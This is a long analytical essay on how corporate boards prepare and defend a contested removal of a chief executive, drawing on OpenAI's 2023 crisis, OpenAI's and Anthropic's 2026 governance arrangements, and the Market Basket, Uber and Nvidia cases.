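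The people who knew the most about the board's reasons eventually wanted Altman back or helped to arrange his return. Sutskever wrote the memo and signed the staff letter. The directors explained all their reasons to Murati, and her name was first on the letter. Shear checked the reasons before he took the job and then helped to negotiate the settlement. If a full explanation did not keep the support of these three, a page of examples would probably not have persuaded 700 others.

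But Sutskever changed sides because he feared for the company, not because he had stopped believing the evidence. By Sunday an explanation had to overcome people's expectation that everyone else was leaving, which few had held on Friday afternoon.

Some staff did care about the reasons. Those who signed the letter complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations. Semafor reported that a week after Altman's return, the lack of details was still unnerving some employees, and several had asked about jobs at competitors. The share sale was going ahead again by then, so money alone cannot explain their unease. Semafor relied on unnamed people and did not establish how many employees felt this way.

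Toner's later disclosures are limited evidence of whether explaining the reasons when Altman was removed would have persuaded anyone. He kept his job after her 2024 interview and again after the 2026 testimony, but by then no board was asking staff to choose between him and a successor, and some of his strongest critics had left the company.

Researchers could test the objection by giving several hundred AI engineers a description of a dismissal and randomly varying whether the board gives specific examples, how much equity the engineer would lose, and how many colleagues have said they will leave. If specific examples made engineers more willing to stay only when they had little equity to lose, the skeptics would be largely right about a company like OpenAI. If the examples worked until about half the colleagues had announced they were leaving, timing would matter more than money. Engineers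 may act differently in a real job than they say they would in an imaginary one, so interviews with OpenAI staff about what they believed on each day of the crisis would be a useful check, even after three years.

The invented figures used earlier for staff decisions suggest that a good explanation could persuade employees to stay while they only half believed an outside job offer, but that few would value it enough to turn down an offer they fully believed. Microsoft announced late on Sunday night that it was hiring Altman, so OpenAI's directors had a little over two days in which a clear account of their reasons had a fair chance of keeping undecided staff.

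## Preparing a removal without alerting the chief executive

A board that wants a successor and a statement of reasons ready on the first day has to prepare both while the chief executive is still in charge. Chief executives normally help with succession planning, but directors who expect a contested removal can't ask for that help. An unusual meeting or a question to a deputy about taking over could reveal their plan.

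OpenAI's directors kept their secret partly by consulting very few people, so few people could warn them about what might go wrong.

### Sutskever's year of waiting

Ilya Sutskever testified that he considered Altman's removal for at least a year without planning it, because he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam."

When several directors left and a majority for removal became possible, the remaining directors had done little to prepare. They were also not used to working together. Sutskever testified that before he raised Altman's management with Helen Toner, he had dealt with her "not too frequently" in 2023, and the same was true of Tasha McCauley.

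The majority was also fragile. Altman's critics had exactly the four votes they needed on a board of six. They would have lost their majority if an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, leaving them with three votes of six, or if Toner had stayed and two allies of Altman had joined, leaving them with four of eight.

Toner's departure from the board was a real possibility. In October 2023 she published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever, who would later join Toner and two other directors as the fourth vote to remove Altman, considered the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least at one point he supported the idea.

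Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience, but the directors may also have feared losing their majority, which is a more sensible reason to hurry. Directors who might lose their majority can't count on having another three months to prepare.

### The 52-page memo

Adam D'Angelo was most likely the director who asked Sutskever for his memo. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

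He sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

That fear was reasonable because the majority was narrow and the memo alleged retaliation against Mira Murati. Altman would also have had more ways to resist while he was still chief executive than he had after his dismissal.

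But secrecy also kept the directors from checking the evidence. The memo suggested that they speak to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up on these suggestions, and he had not discussed them with the other directors. Under questioning, he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation."

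Further investigation would also have risked a leak. Three other executives, Brad Lightcap, Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, could have confirmed or disputed parts of the memo. If the directors had interviewed all six, they would have had about a 74 percent chance of keeping the secret, using the earlier invented figure of a 5 percent risk per person. They could have lowered the risk by focusing on the two or three most important allegations and interviewing only the people who had seen those events.

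Sending the memo by disappearing email was a poor precaution. Directors need to reread the evidence before they vote and may have to defend their decision in court, where deleting relevant documents can count against them. Lawyers kept copies anyway, and the memo became an exhibit. An outside law firm could have held one permanent copy and let each director read it there.

### Warning the chief executive openly

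A board can avoid much of the secrecy by telling the chief executive what is wrong. If directors discover that he has misreported a safety approval, they can raise it with him that week, record his answer and tell him what must change. If he does it again six months later, they have openly documented grounds for removing him. He has also had a chance to reply. The WilmerHale review found that OpenAI's board did not give Altman that chance.

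A fair warning also makes the decision easier to explain. Staff may still disagree with the dismissal, but the board can tell anyone who calls it a coup, "We told him in April." Murati had complained to Altman directly and wanted him to change, so she might have found it easier to support a board that had tried the same thing.

A chief executive who has been warned may start looking for votes to keep his job. This matters much less if six of the board's seven directors are independent and agree about the problem. At OpenAI, the attempt would have ended if one director had changed their mind, so a warning could have taken away the board's only chance to act. The best time to warn a chief executive is therefore early, when directors would be content for him to improve and stay. A board that has overlooked the problem for a year has largely given up this option.

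### Making preparation routine

If directors review the emergency plan every year, they can choose a successor without revealing what they think of the chief executive. The chief executive can suggest names and then leave the room while the independent directors rank them. The lead independent director keeps the final list.

The fixed date matters because people draw conclusions from anything unusual. As an invented example, suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 5 percent chance in any year that the board is considering removal. If directors review succession in 90 percent of the years when they are considering removal and 10 percent of other years, a review should raise the chief executive's estimate to about 32 percent. If they review it every year, the estimate stays at 5 percent. The same reasoning applies to private meetings and to hiring a lawyer.

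The table shows which parts of the work a board can do every year and which it must leave until it is seriously considering removal.

| Task | Every year | Only before a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | Rank people who could take over the same day | Ask one of them to replace a chief executive who objects |
| Evidence | Interview senior executives about how the chief executive is doing | Check particular allegations |
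| Legal advice | Retain a firm that works only for the independent directors | Draft the resolution and the statement of grounds |
| Staff | Keep a current list of the researchers whom others would follow | Decide who will call them, and when |

The annual interviews would have been especially useful at OpenAI. A director who spoke to ten executives every autumn could have asked all of them whether they got straight answers from Altman, and being invited to an interview would not have revealed that the board had concerns about him. Murati might then have told the board about her complaints directly, leaving directors time to compare them with other people's accounts.

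A regular calendar also reduces legal risk. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), a board privately agreed to replace its chief executive, who was also a director, and did so at a regular meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are not entitled to advance notice of what a regular meeting will decide. It also held that a director whom the others have deceived can ask a court to undo the decision, but this chief executive lost because he had gone along with his replacement for too long. Directors may therefore keep quiet about their intentions, but they should not invent a reason for a meeting.

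### What a standing plan leaves out

The plan cannot state the grounds for removal, because the events that would justify it may not have happened yet. Directors can record incidents as they learn of them, in the notes of their sessions without management. But if nobody mentions the growing file to the chief executive, it starts to look like an ambush, so directors should normally raise each incident with him as well.

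The plan also cannot settle whether the successor will agree to take over after a contested dismissal. The board could ask every candidate each year whether they would serve after a dismissal, and asking everyone would reveal little about its intentions. The board can take anyone who says no off the list, but a yes is much less useful because the candidate is agreeing to replace a hypothetical chief executive for unstated reasons. The candidate also has not yet had to meet the other conditions for a successor. Still, if asked, Murati might have told the directors a year in advance that she would serve only if they could justify their decision to the staff.

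The board has to prepare in secret for some time, and it must decide how long. In an example with invented figures, a removal has a 30 percent chance of holding with no preparation and at most a 60 percent chance with unlimited preparation. Each week of work closes half the remaining gap to 60 percent, so one week raises the chance to 45 percent and two weeks raise it to 52.5 percent. Each week also brings a 10 percent chance that the chief executive finds out, which would cut the removal's chance of holding to 10 percent.

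Allowing for leaks, the overall chance of success is about 42 percent after one week, peaks at 44 percent after two and falls below 42 percent after four, so the board should act after two weeks. If the board has already done the equivalent of the first week's work as part of a standing plan, it should act after one more week, when the overall chance is about 48 percent. The improvement is modest, but the board has to keep the removal secret for only half as long.

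### OpenAI's arrangements in 2026

OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and can appoint and remove all of its directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company's board would normally decide whether to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. If it refused, the Foundation could replace the directors with people who would dismiss him.

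This second route adds less than it seems to, because almost every Foundation director also sits on the company's board (Fortune, 2026), so most of them would have to replace themselves. Stokel-Walker mentions two exceptions. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

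Fortune also quoted the governance scholar Jesse Fried, who argues that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023." Altman proposed Bret Taylor and Larry Summers in 2023 but had to accept D'Angelo, and those three recruited others, so Fortune slightly oversimplifies when it says that Altman selected the current board. Still, it is hard to imagine this board quietly assembling four critics of Altman.

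The directors also can probably no longer use the quickest method, written consent by a majority, which the charity's bylaws allowed in 2023. Under Delaware's default rule, Altman could block a written consent if he is a director of the company. The other directors would then have to hold a meeting he was entitled to attend, or the Foundation would first have to remove him from the company's board.

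OpenAI's directors may now find it easier to get firsthand evidence. The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, cites Kolter's testimony that the committee has used its authority to delay releases. A committee that regularly uses this authority has good reason to ask for records and question staff, so its members need not rely on Altman's word about safety reviews.

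Less is known about who would take over. Altman discussed succession in a Forbes interview in February 2026, and Agarwal (2026) reported in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* that he ultimately wants to hand leadership of the company to an AI system. Altman reasoned that if OpenAI is trying to build AI that can run companies, it should be willing to let AI run OpenAI, and said, "I should be the most willing to do that."

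Altman's ambition to hand over to an AI chief executive has no date and leaves the timing to him, so it would not help a director who needed a replacement within days. A board that removed him would need a successor whom staff, banks and governments would accept at once, and for now that successor would have to be human. An AI chief executive also could not join the board, because Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons.

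Turnover among the people around Altman has been high. Murati and Sutskever, for example, both left in 2024 and founded competitors. Weiss Ratings' *OpenAI's Revolving Door Leadership Leaves Big Questions Ahead of Its IPO* argues that investors should give succession more weight at a company where they will have little influence over the board. It illustrates the stakes with a hypothetical 10 percent discount for uncertainty about governance and execution, which would take about $85 billion off a valuation of $852 billion. The newsletter sells investment advice, but its point about succession is sound. When deputies leave this often, directors should revise the emergency list whenever someone on it resigns rather than wait for a yearly review.

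Brockman is still OpenAI's president and has taken on a larger role. He would be an obvious person to step in if Altman fell ill, since he helped to found the company and knows its research, but he would be close to the worst choice if the board dismissed Altman, because last time he quit the same day and helped to organize Altman's return. OpenAI's directors therefore need a different replacement in mind for each situation, and the more of the company Brockman runs, the harder it will be to manage without him.

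OpenAI may soon have to reveal more because it filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A company that files this way can keep its prospectus private until shortly before it begins marketing the shares, and Weiss Ratings described the public version as still to come.

### Anthropic's arrangements in 2026

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and became a listed company on 19 November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders control the vote on the other three. They do this through a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

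The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses directors, and the board chooses and oversees the chief executive. But the four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss him without any votes from the founders' side if they all agreed.

The trust's directors can outvote the rest of the board only if the trustees fill all four of the trust's seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post about the company's charter before the listing, reports that one of the four was empty in early October. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the other three. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. If Razavi had sided with the Amodeis, the vote would have been tied three to three.

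The charter let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have tried to cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, although that would have invited a lawsuit. The rule may not have survived the listing, because Anthropic needed a new charter to create the founders' special share. Even without the rule, a tied vote would have left him in the post.

OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman from the board when they dismissed him, but the trust's directors at Anthropic could not do that to Dario Amodei, because the founders control the vote on his seat. He could remain a director, with Daniela Amodei as chair, while the board looked for his successor. The other directors would need a separate committee to discuss anything they did not want him to hear.

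His supporters would also find it harder to reverse the decision. Only the trustees, who choose their own successors, can replace the trust's four directors; the founders and public shareholders cannot. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Staff who wanted Amodei back would have to persuade the directors to reinstate him or the trustees to replace the directors.

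This protection has two weak points. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The trust's governing agreement is also unpublished, and loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If so, investors who wanted Amodei reinstated might be able to get rid of the trustees, but outsiders can't tell how many votes that would take.

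Anthropic's listing documents do cover a future without its founders. Lichtenberg reports that the special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that the board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. These rules determine who will elect directors, perhaps decades from now, but they don't identify anyone who would run Anthropic if Amodei left next week.

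Anthropic's prospectus treats Dario Amodei's importance to the company as a risk to investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists his reputation among the things that could hurt the business. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, would be a natural stand-in if he were ill. But after a contested removal she would be replacing her brother, and the other senior founders have worked with him since before Anthropic existed.

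She also sits on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. Nasdaq rules normally require independent directors for that work, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, KSL reports. Many companies give succession planning to this committee, but at Anthropic it would be the wrong place to discuss a contested removal. Hastings, as lead independent director, could instead discuss it in the private sessions that Nasdaq requires independent directors to hold, even at exempt companies.

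### What the companies could disclose

Neither company appears to have publicly named an emergency successor. Outsiders don't know whether either board has a confidential list of candidates, when it last reviewed one, or whether anyone on the list has discussed taking over after a dismissal. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

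Anthropic's Nasdaq listing gives outsiders only limited help. The New York Stock Exchange's rule on succession guidelines does not apply to Nasdaq companies. Anthropic's shareholders could propose that the board report on succession, if the SEC keeps the rule that allows such proposals, but the founders have enough votes to defeat any they dislike.

Both boards have good reasons to keep successors' names private, since a publicly named successor may become a rival or a target for recruiters. They could still publish a short statement of the procedure, confirming that independent directors review an emergency plan every year without management present, that the plan covers dismissal as well as illness, and that the directors have their own lawyer. The chief executive would learn nothing from it about the board's intentions, and would have less reason to worry the next time the directors met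 alone.

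## Removals tested at Market Basket, Uber and Nvidia

OpenAI's directors lost the support of their interim chief executive, their main partner and their staff in one weekend, so it is hard to tell which loss did the most damage. Cases at three other companies help separate the effects. Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, dismissed the same chief executive in 2014 and 2025, and he returned after the first dismissal but not the second. The ride-hailing company Uber had no successor ready when its co-founder left as chief executive in 2017, yet he never got the job back. The chipmaker Nvidia had a capable interim chief executive in November 2026 and still reinstated Jensen Huang after 11 days.

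Only the two Market Basket cases are strictly removals. Travis Kalanick of Uber and Huang both resigned under pressure, and the test in their cases is whether the board stood by the resignation.

| | Market Basket, 2014 | Market Basket, 2025 | Uber, 2017 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the chief executive left | Dismissal | Suspension, then dismissal | Resignation under pressure | Resignation under pressure |
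| Who took over | Two outsiders | A group of executives, then the finance chief | A committee of executives, then an outsider | The finance chief |
| Who knew beforehand | The family feud was already public | Lawyers, publicists and a possible stand-in | The investors who demanded it | Press reports had already put his position in doubt |
| Reason given | He withheld information from the board | Alleged plans for a staff walkout | Investors had asked him to step aside | Conduct inconsistent with the company's code |
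| What staff did | Walked out for weeks | Mostly stayed at work | More than 1,000 signed a petition | A petition circulated, with an unverified count |
| What owners or investors did | The majority sold their shares to him and his sisters | The majority backed the board | Five large investors wanted him out | Prominent shareholders wanted him back |
| Did it hold? | No | Yes, so far | Yes | No |

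### How Market Basket's staff won in 2014

Arthur T. Demoulas, a grandson of Market Basket's founders, became its chief executive in 2008. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), the later ruling on his second dismissal, describes him as an excellent operator who saw little need for a board. Two branches of the family shared control until June 2014, when a relative who had usually backed Demoulas sided with his cousins, giving them a majority of the shares. The cousins replaced two directors, and the new board dismissed him for failing to give it information or meet its members.

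The board hired two outside executives, Felicia Thornton and James Gooch, to run the company jointly. Like Emmett Shear at OpenAI, they had no following among the staff. Employees walked out for weeks, customers boycotted the stores and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. In August the cousins agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, which the buyers financed with debt. Demoulas returned as chief executive under a new board.

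Demoulas says he had nothing to do with the walkout. Laster didn't believe him, partly because Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family dismissed him. A few loyal managers may well have started the walkout, but they could not have ordered thousands of customers to shop elsewhere, so many people must have joined for their own reasons.

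Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff as a group, but no competitor made such an offer to Market Basket's employees. They didn't need one, because they could stop deliveries without taking another job, and a supermarket starts losing money as soon as deliveries stop. A board can therefore face a successful revolt even if nobody is trying to recruit its staff.

### What the directors did differently in 2025

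The sisters later fell out with Demoulas over his refusal to share information and his wish to pass the company to his children. Each sister owned about 20 percent of the shares and he owned about 28 percent, so the sisters together could outvote him. Between 2019 and 2023 they elected three independent directors to the five-member board: the investor Steven Collins, the corporate lawyer Jay Hachigian and the real estate executive Michael Keyes.

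All three directors believed Demoulas had been behind the 2014 walkout and would try to start another. They planned for a fight from the start, unlike OpenAI's directors, who expected a smooth handover.

In August 2024 they also handed him a list of five requests: to present budgets, get approval for projects costing more than $10 million, bring department heads to board meetings, refrain from celebrating the 2014 walkout, and help find a successor other than his children. Five days later a publicity campaign celebrating the walkout began. Laster found that he never made concrete progress on any of the five.

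By January 2025 Demoulas was asking the directors one by one whether they would dismiss him despite the company's strong results. Two said they would, depending on the circumstances, and Keyes said he didn't know. The directors could no longer hide their unhappiness, but they needed to keep only the date of his removal secret. They had a majority on the board, and the sisters decided who sat on it, so Demoulas could not save himself by winning over one director.

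Over the next four months they prepared:

- In January, Hachigian asked Stephen Bebis, a close friend of one sister, whether he would serve as interim chief executive. He had not yet discussed this with the rest of the board.
- Later that month, Hachigian and Collins asked a recently retired executive whether staff would walk out if anything happened to Demoulas. He doubted it.
- In April, a nephew of Demoulas who managed part of the business told them that lieutenants were pressing store managers to be ready to choose sides. A retired executive had heard the same.
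- The directors then learned that Demoulas had paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for their support in 2014, without asking the board.
- They hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, engaged three public relations firms through it, and began drafting suspension letters and press statements.
- On 16 May they formed a committee of themselves with the board's full powers, because they expected Demoulas's remaining ally on the board, Bill Shea, to tell him their plans.

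On 28 May Hachigian and Collins hand-delivered the letters suspending Demoulas with pay pending an investigation, along with his top lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law. The company issued a press release that day, and all three directors spoke to reporters, citing "credible allegations" that the suspended group was organizing a walkout. Employees had a specific reason for the suspensions within hours, whether or not they believed it.

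Suspending the lieutenants was probably the most important difference from 2014. Demoulas's supporters lost their authority over the stores on the same day he did, before they could use it to organize a walkout. OpenAI's board left every senior executive except Altman in place, and most of them used their positions to work for his return.

A suspension is also easier to defend than a dismissal. The directors only had to show that the allegations deserved an investigation, and they were asking staff to wait for its results. Quinn Emanuel interviewed the directors and 24 current or former employees, and concluded in its report of 2 September that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout, work slowdown and boycott if he lost his job. Mediation failed, and the board dismissed him on 9 September, 15 weeks after suspending him.

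The directors did not use Bebis. A group of executives ran the company during the suspension, and the finance chief then became interim chief executive. Unlike Thornton and Gooch, they all already knew the stores and their staff.

Demoulas's spokesperson called the suspension a hostile takeover. A website supporting him published contact details for the directors and his sisters, who received death threats. In August a newspaper column called for a boycott, which his supporters' campaign then promoted. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to rally employees until the company obtained an injunction. None of this led to protests like those of 2014, and Laster found that the company had performed well since Demoulas's dismissal.

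It is hard to say how much of that was due to preparation. The suspensions may have prevented a walkout, or too few employees may have wanted one, as the retired executive had thought in January. The warnings that prompted the directors to act were secondhand, and one came from a son of the sister most hostile to Demoulas. The firm that investigated him was also advising the directors who had suspended him. The directors also made mistakes in public. Keyes told a reporter that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather burn the company down than not be in charge, but admitted at trial that he couldn't remember who had told him.

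The sisters' majority helped, but the cousins had a majority in 2014 and still sold. This time, Demoulas no longer had his sisters as partners in a purchase. Collins had valued the company at $4.8 billion or more in 2024. At that price, the sisters' 61 percent would have cost about $2.9 billion, before allowing for debt, and Demoulas would have had to raise the money without them. A second walkout might still have forced the sisters to negotiate, so the directors had good reason to prevent one.

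### What the court decided

The three directors asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm that they had validly dismissed Demoulas. By the trial, nobody disputed that they had followed the rules, so Demoulas had to prove that they had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters. On 20 April 2026, Laster ruled that Demoulas had not proved this.

The judge accepted that the business was doing well, but held that directors may also consider whether a chief executive accepts oversight and can work with the shareholders. He held that they could act on rumors, since the rules of evidence do not apply in a boardroom, and could decide how much to investigate first. He called it "prudent" to hire advisers and work out a detailed strategy beforehand. The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes in *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance in CEO Removal* (2026) that directors need not wait for harm if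 they see a credible risk.

The ruling also helps boards that want to prepare in secret. Some older Delaware decisions gave a chief executive who had the power to change the board an extra right to advance warning. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), two directors dismissed a founder who held more than 70 percent of the votes. The court undid their decision because they had kept the plan from him until he could no longer use those votes to replace them.

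Laster considers such decisions wrong and effectively overruled. In his view, the test is now whether the board used deception, as in the *Klaassen* case described earlier, and a chief executive with the votes to change the board is not entitled to extra warning. A special meeting is riskier than a regular one if the bylaws require notice of its business, because leaving out a planned dismissal can be misleading. He also warns that using a committee to shut out a director for too long may be unfair.

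A founder who controls the votes could still challenge this reading on appeal. One trial judge's opinion does not bind the Delaware Supreme Court, which wrote in 2016 that it was reluctant to encourage "Pearl Harbor-like plans" by factions of a board.

A spokesperson for Demoulas told Boston 25 News that Demoulas had decided not to appeal because the courts overwhelmingly favor boards, though he would continue his efforts in other ways. His removal has therefore held so far, but he remains a large shareholder with a loyal following.

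### Why the petition at Uber failed

In February 2017, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, publicly described sexual harassment at the company and managers' failure to deal with it. Investigations and more bad news followed. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive, took a leave of absence in June. A week later, five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, gave him a letter demanding that he resign, and he did the same day. He kept his board seat and a large block of votes.

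Uber was badly prepared by the usual standards. It had no chief operating officer or permanent finance chief, so a committee of 14 executives ran it for more than two months. Within days of Kalanick's resignation, more than 1,000 employees had signed a petition asking the board to bring him back in an operational role.

The petition was much weaker than the OpenAI letter, which nearly the whole staff signed. Uber had roughly 14,000 employees and fewer than one in ten signed, so anyone who saw the number could infer that most colleagues were staying. Even the lowest tipping point in the earlier invented OpenAI example was 20 percent of the staff. Uber's signatories also made a request rather than threatening to resign together, and no company had offered to hire them as a group under Kalanick.

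At OpenAI, investors worked for the founder's return, but some of Uber's most important backers had forced Kalanick out and had no reason to threaten the board on his behalf. Benchmark went further in August and sued him to reduce his power over the board.

The reasons for the resignation had been in the news for months, so unlike OpenAI's staff, employees did not have to guess at them. Some disagreed with the resignation, but many had experienced the problems themselves, which made a petition to restore the old leadership unlikely to unite them.

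Kalanick seems to have hoped to return, and he still had allies among the directors. In August his co-founder Garrett Camp told staff that Kalanick would not be coming back as chief executive. At the end of the month the board chose Dara Khosrowshahi, who ran the travel company Expedia. In January 2018 the investment company SoftBank led a large purchase of Uber shares. Changes that accompanied the deal removed the extra votes from the founders' and early investors' shares. Kalanick left the board in December 2019.

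Uber's experience suggests that a board can make a removal last without having a successor ready. The company went more than two months without a chief executive, and Kalanick's removal held because staff were divided, investors wanted the change and he had no new company to offer his supporters. A named successor would have made the summer less chaotic, but probably wasn't needed to keep him out.

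### Jensen Huang's 11 days away from Nvidia

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had run it ever since. On 12 November 2026 the board announced that it had accepted his resignation. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), he resigned amid reports of alleged extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom U.S. officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, immediately became interim chief executive, and the board began searching for a permanent one.

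Tully (2026), in the Fortune article *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit*, reported that Huang had 60 direct reports and no clear heir. Despite the headline, Tully cautions that it is unclear whether the board had an emergency plan that named Kress or improvised. One of the three retired chief executives he interviewed thought the directors had panicked, but that person was judging from outside.

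On the first day, someone took over immediately and the company kept running, which is what an emergency plan would have produced. But the board clearly lacked a candidate for the permanent job. Kress's published career includes no job running a whole business, so Tully considered her very likely a temporary choice.

She performed well in it. On 17 November she led the quarterly earnings call and raised the company's forecasts. Harvey Jones, the new chair, told analysts on the same call that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He said Huang had resigned after disclosing behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct (Kahl, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*).

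Within days, prominent shareholders urged the board to keep open the possibility of Huang's return, and well-known technology executives campaigned for him online. Supporters also circulated a petition, but nobody had verified its count of employee signatures. There is no sign that staff threatened to resign together, as OpenAI's employees did, so the petition is weak evidence of what they would have done.

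Meanwhile the board looked outside the company and approached Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, who had spent seven years at Nvidia. The Financial Times reported the approach, according to *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days* (Petrone, 2026). On 23 November Haas extended his contract at Arm through 2033.

That same day Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and board member. They said that after a series of meetings they were satisfied with his candor and his ability to lead. They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which left them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that Kress went back to being only finance chief. Huang thanked Kress, Jones and the rest of the board.

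The shares rose by about 30 percent on the news, according to an opinion article by Petrone, an executive coach. Investors learned both that Huang was coming back and that the government did not regard him as a security risk, which made trouble for the company itself less likely. Some of the rise might have happened if he had been cleared but stayed away, so the figure does not show exactly how much investors valued him.

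### Whether the board had an alternative

Petrone argues that the directors took Huang back because they had run out of options. A board can hold a chief executive to account only if the company could manage without that person. Nvidia's board had a finance chief doing two jobs, one outside candidate and investors who wanted Huang. Once the outside candidate was no longer available, the board could not refuse Huang. Petrone adds that the board is now weaker, because Huang and everyone else have seen that it had nobody to replace him.

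The order of events only partly supports this argument. Haas's new contract and Huang's reinstatement became public on the same day. The directors may have known for days that Haas would stay at Arm, or they may have lost interest in him once they expected Huang to return. A report that they approached Haas also doesn't show that they offered him the job.

On 17 November, Henriques (2026) and two Yale colleagues, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, argued in *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* that Nvidia's strong results proved it did not need Huang back. They praised Kress's command of the earnings call and wrote that Jones had definitely ruled out a return. Six days later, a return became possible again.

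The results are weaker evidence than claimed, because customers order Nvidia's chips well ahead and the quarter had ended before Huang resigned. The figures therefore reflect his leadership as much as anyone's. They do show that the company faced no immediate financial emergency, so Kress could have continued for several months while the board searched. The research on slow successions discussed earlier mostly supports waiting, but not for companies with volatile share prices, so Nvidia's directors had some reason to hurry.

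Nvidia's board had Kress as interim chief executive for the winter but no permanent successor whom investors already trusted, and it was unwilling to spend months finding one while investors demanded Huang. Kress stayed loyal to the board's arrangement, as far as outsiders can tell, and did the job well, but a reliable interim was not enough. A candidate whom the directors had developed inside the company over several years would have helped far more than an emergency plan.

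### President Trump's part in the decision

President Donald Trump wrote on Sunday 22 November that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang and that doing so would be best for the company and the country. Orton reported that after the announcement, Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials knew of nothing illegal in Huang's behavior and did not see his return as a danger to national security. Trump also told CNBC that his personal assurance had settled the decision.

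Trump has an obvious interest in taking credit, but the board's announcement supports much of his account. The board based its confidence about national security on what the government had told it. Trump also knew the result early. Shortly before the announcement, he told a PBS reporter that Huang was "back where he should be", and when asked what he meant, he said that Huang soon would be.

The date of the vote is less certain. Kahl says it took place on Sunday, the day of Trump's post, while Nvidia gave only the date of the announcement, Monday. If the board met with Huang several times, those meetings must have begun before the post, so Trump's public message probably came late in a process already moving toward reinstatement. Officials' earlier private comments may have mattered more.

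The directors could not have settled the security question alone because they had no access to the government's intelligence, and reinstating someone whom officials considered a risk would have been reckless. Huang's return therefore probably required an assurance from the government. But the assurance only removed an objection to his return and did not oblige the board to reinstate him. If a trusted successor had already been in charge, the same assurance might have ended the security dispute and left Huang in retirement.

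The president's public support also made refusal harder. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its most advanced chips in some countries, and Trump mentioned an internal investigation into the company's compliance with export controls in the same statement that welcomed Huang back. There is no evidence that anyone threatened the company, but few boards would find it easy to refuse a president whose officials decide what they can export.

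### The case for reinstating Huang

Speaking for the board, Jones said that Huang was the right person to lead Nvidia and that his return was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. The directors had questioned Huang, heard from the government and changed their minds. As safeguards, they also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and began a search for the company's first chief compliance officer.

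The case for letting Huang return is stronger than some critics allow. On 12 November the directors had limited information and were responding to new reports of a possible foreign intelligence operation. If they later learned that Huang had been open with them and that the government was not worried, the facts had changed. A board should not keep out a chief executive just because its chair has publicly said it will. Every month without a permanent leader also did some harm to a company where Huang had been the only chief executive for 33 years.

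Among the critics, Kahl concedes that reinstatement may have been the least damaging option by then, and Petrone accepts that Huang may prove to be the right leader for Nvidia's future.

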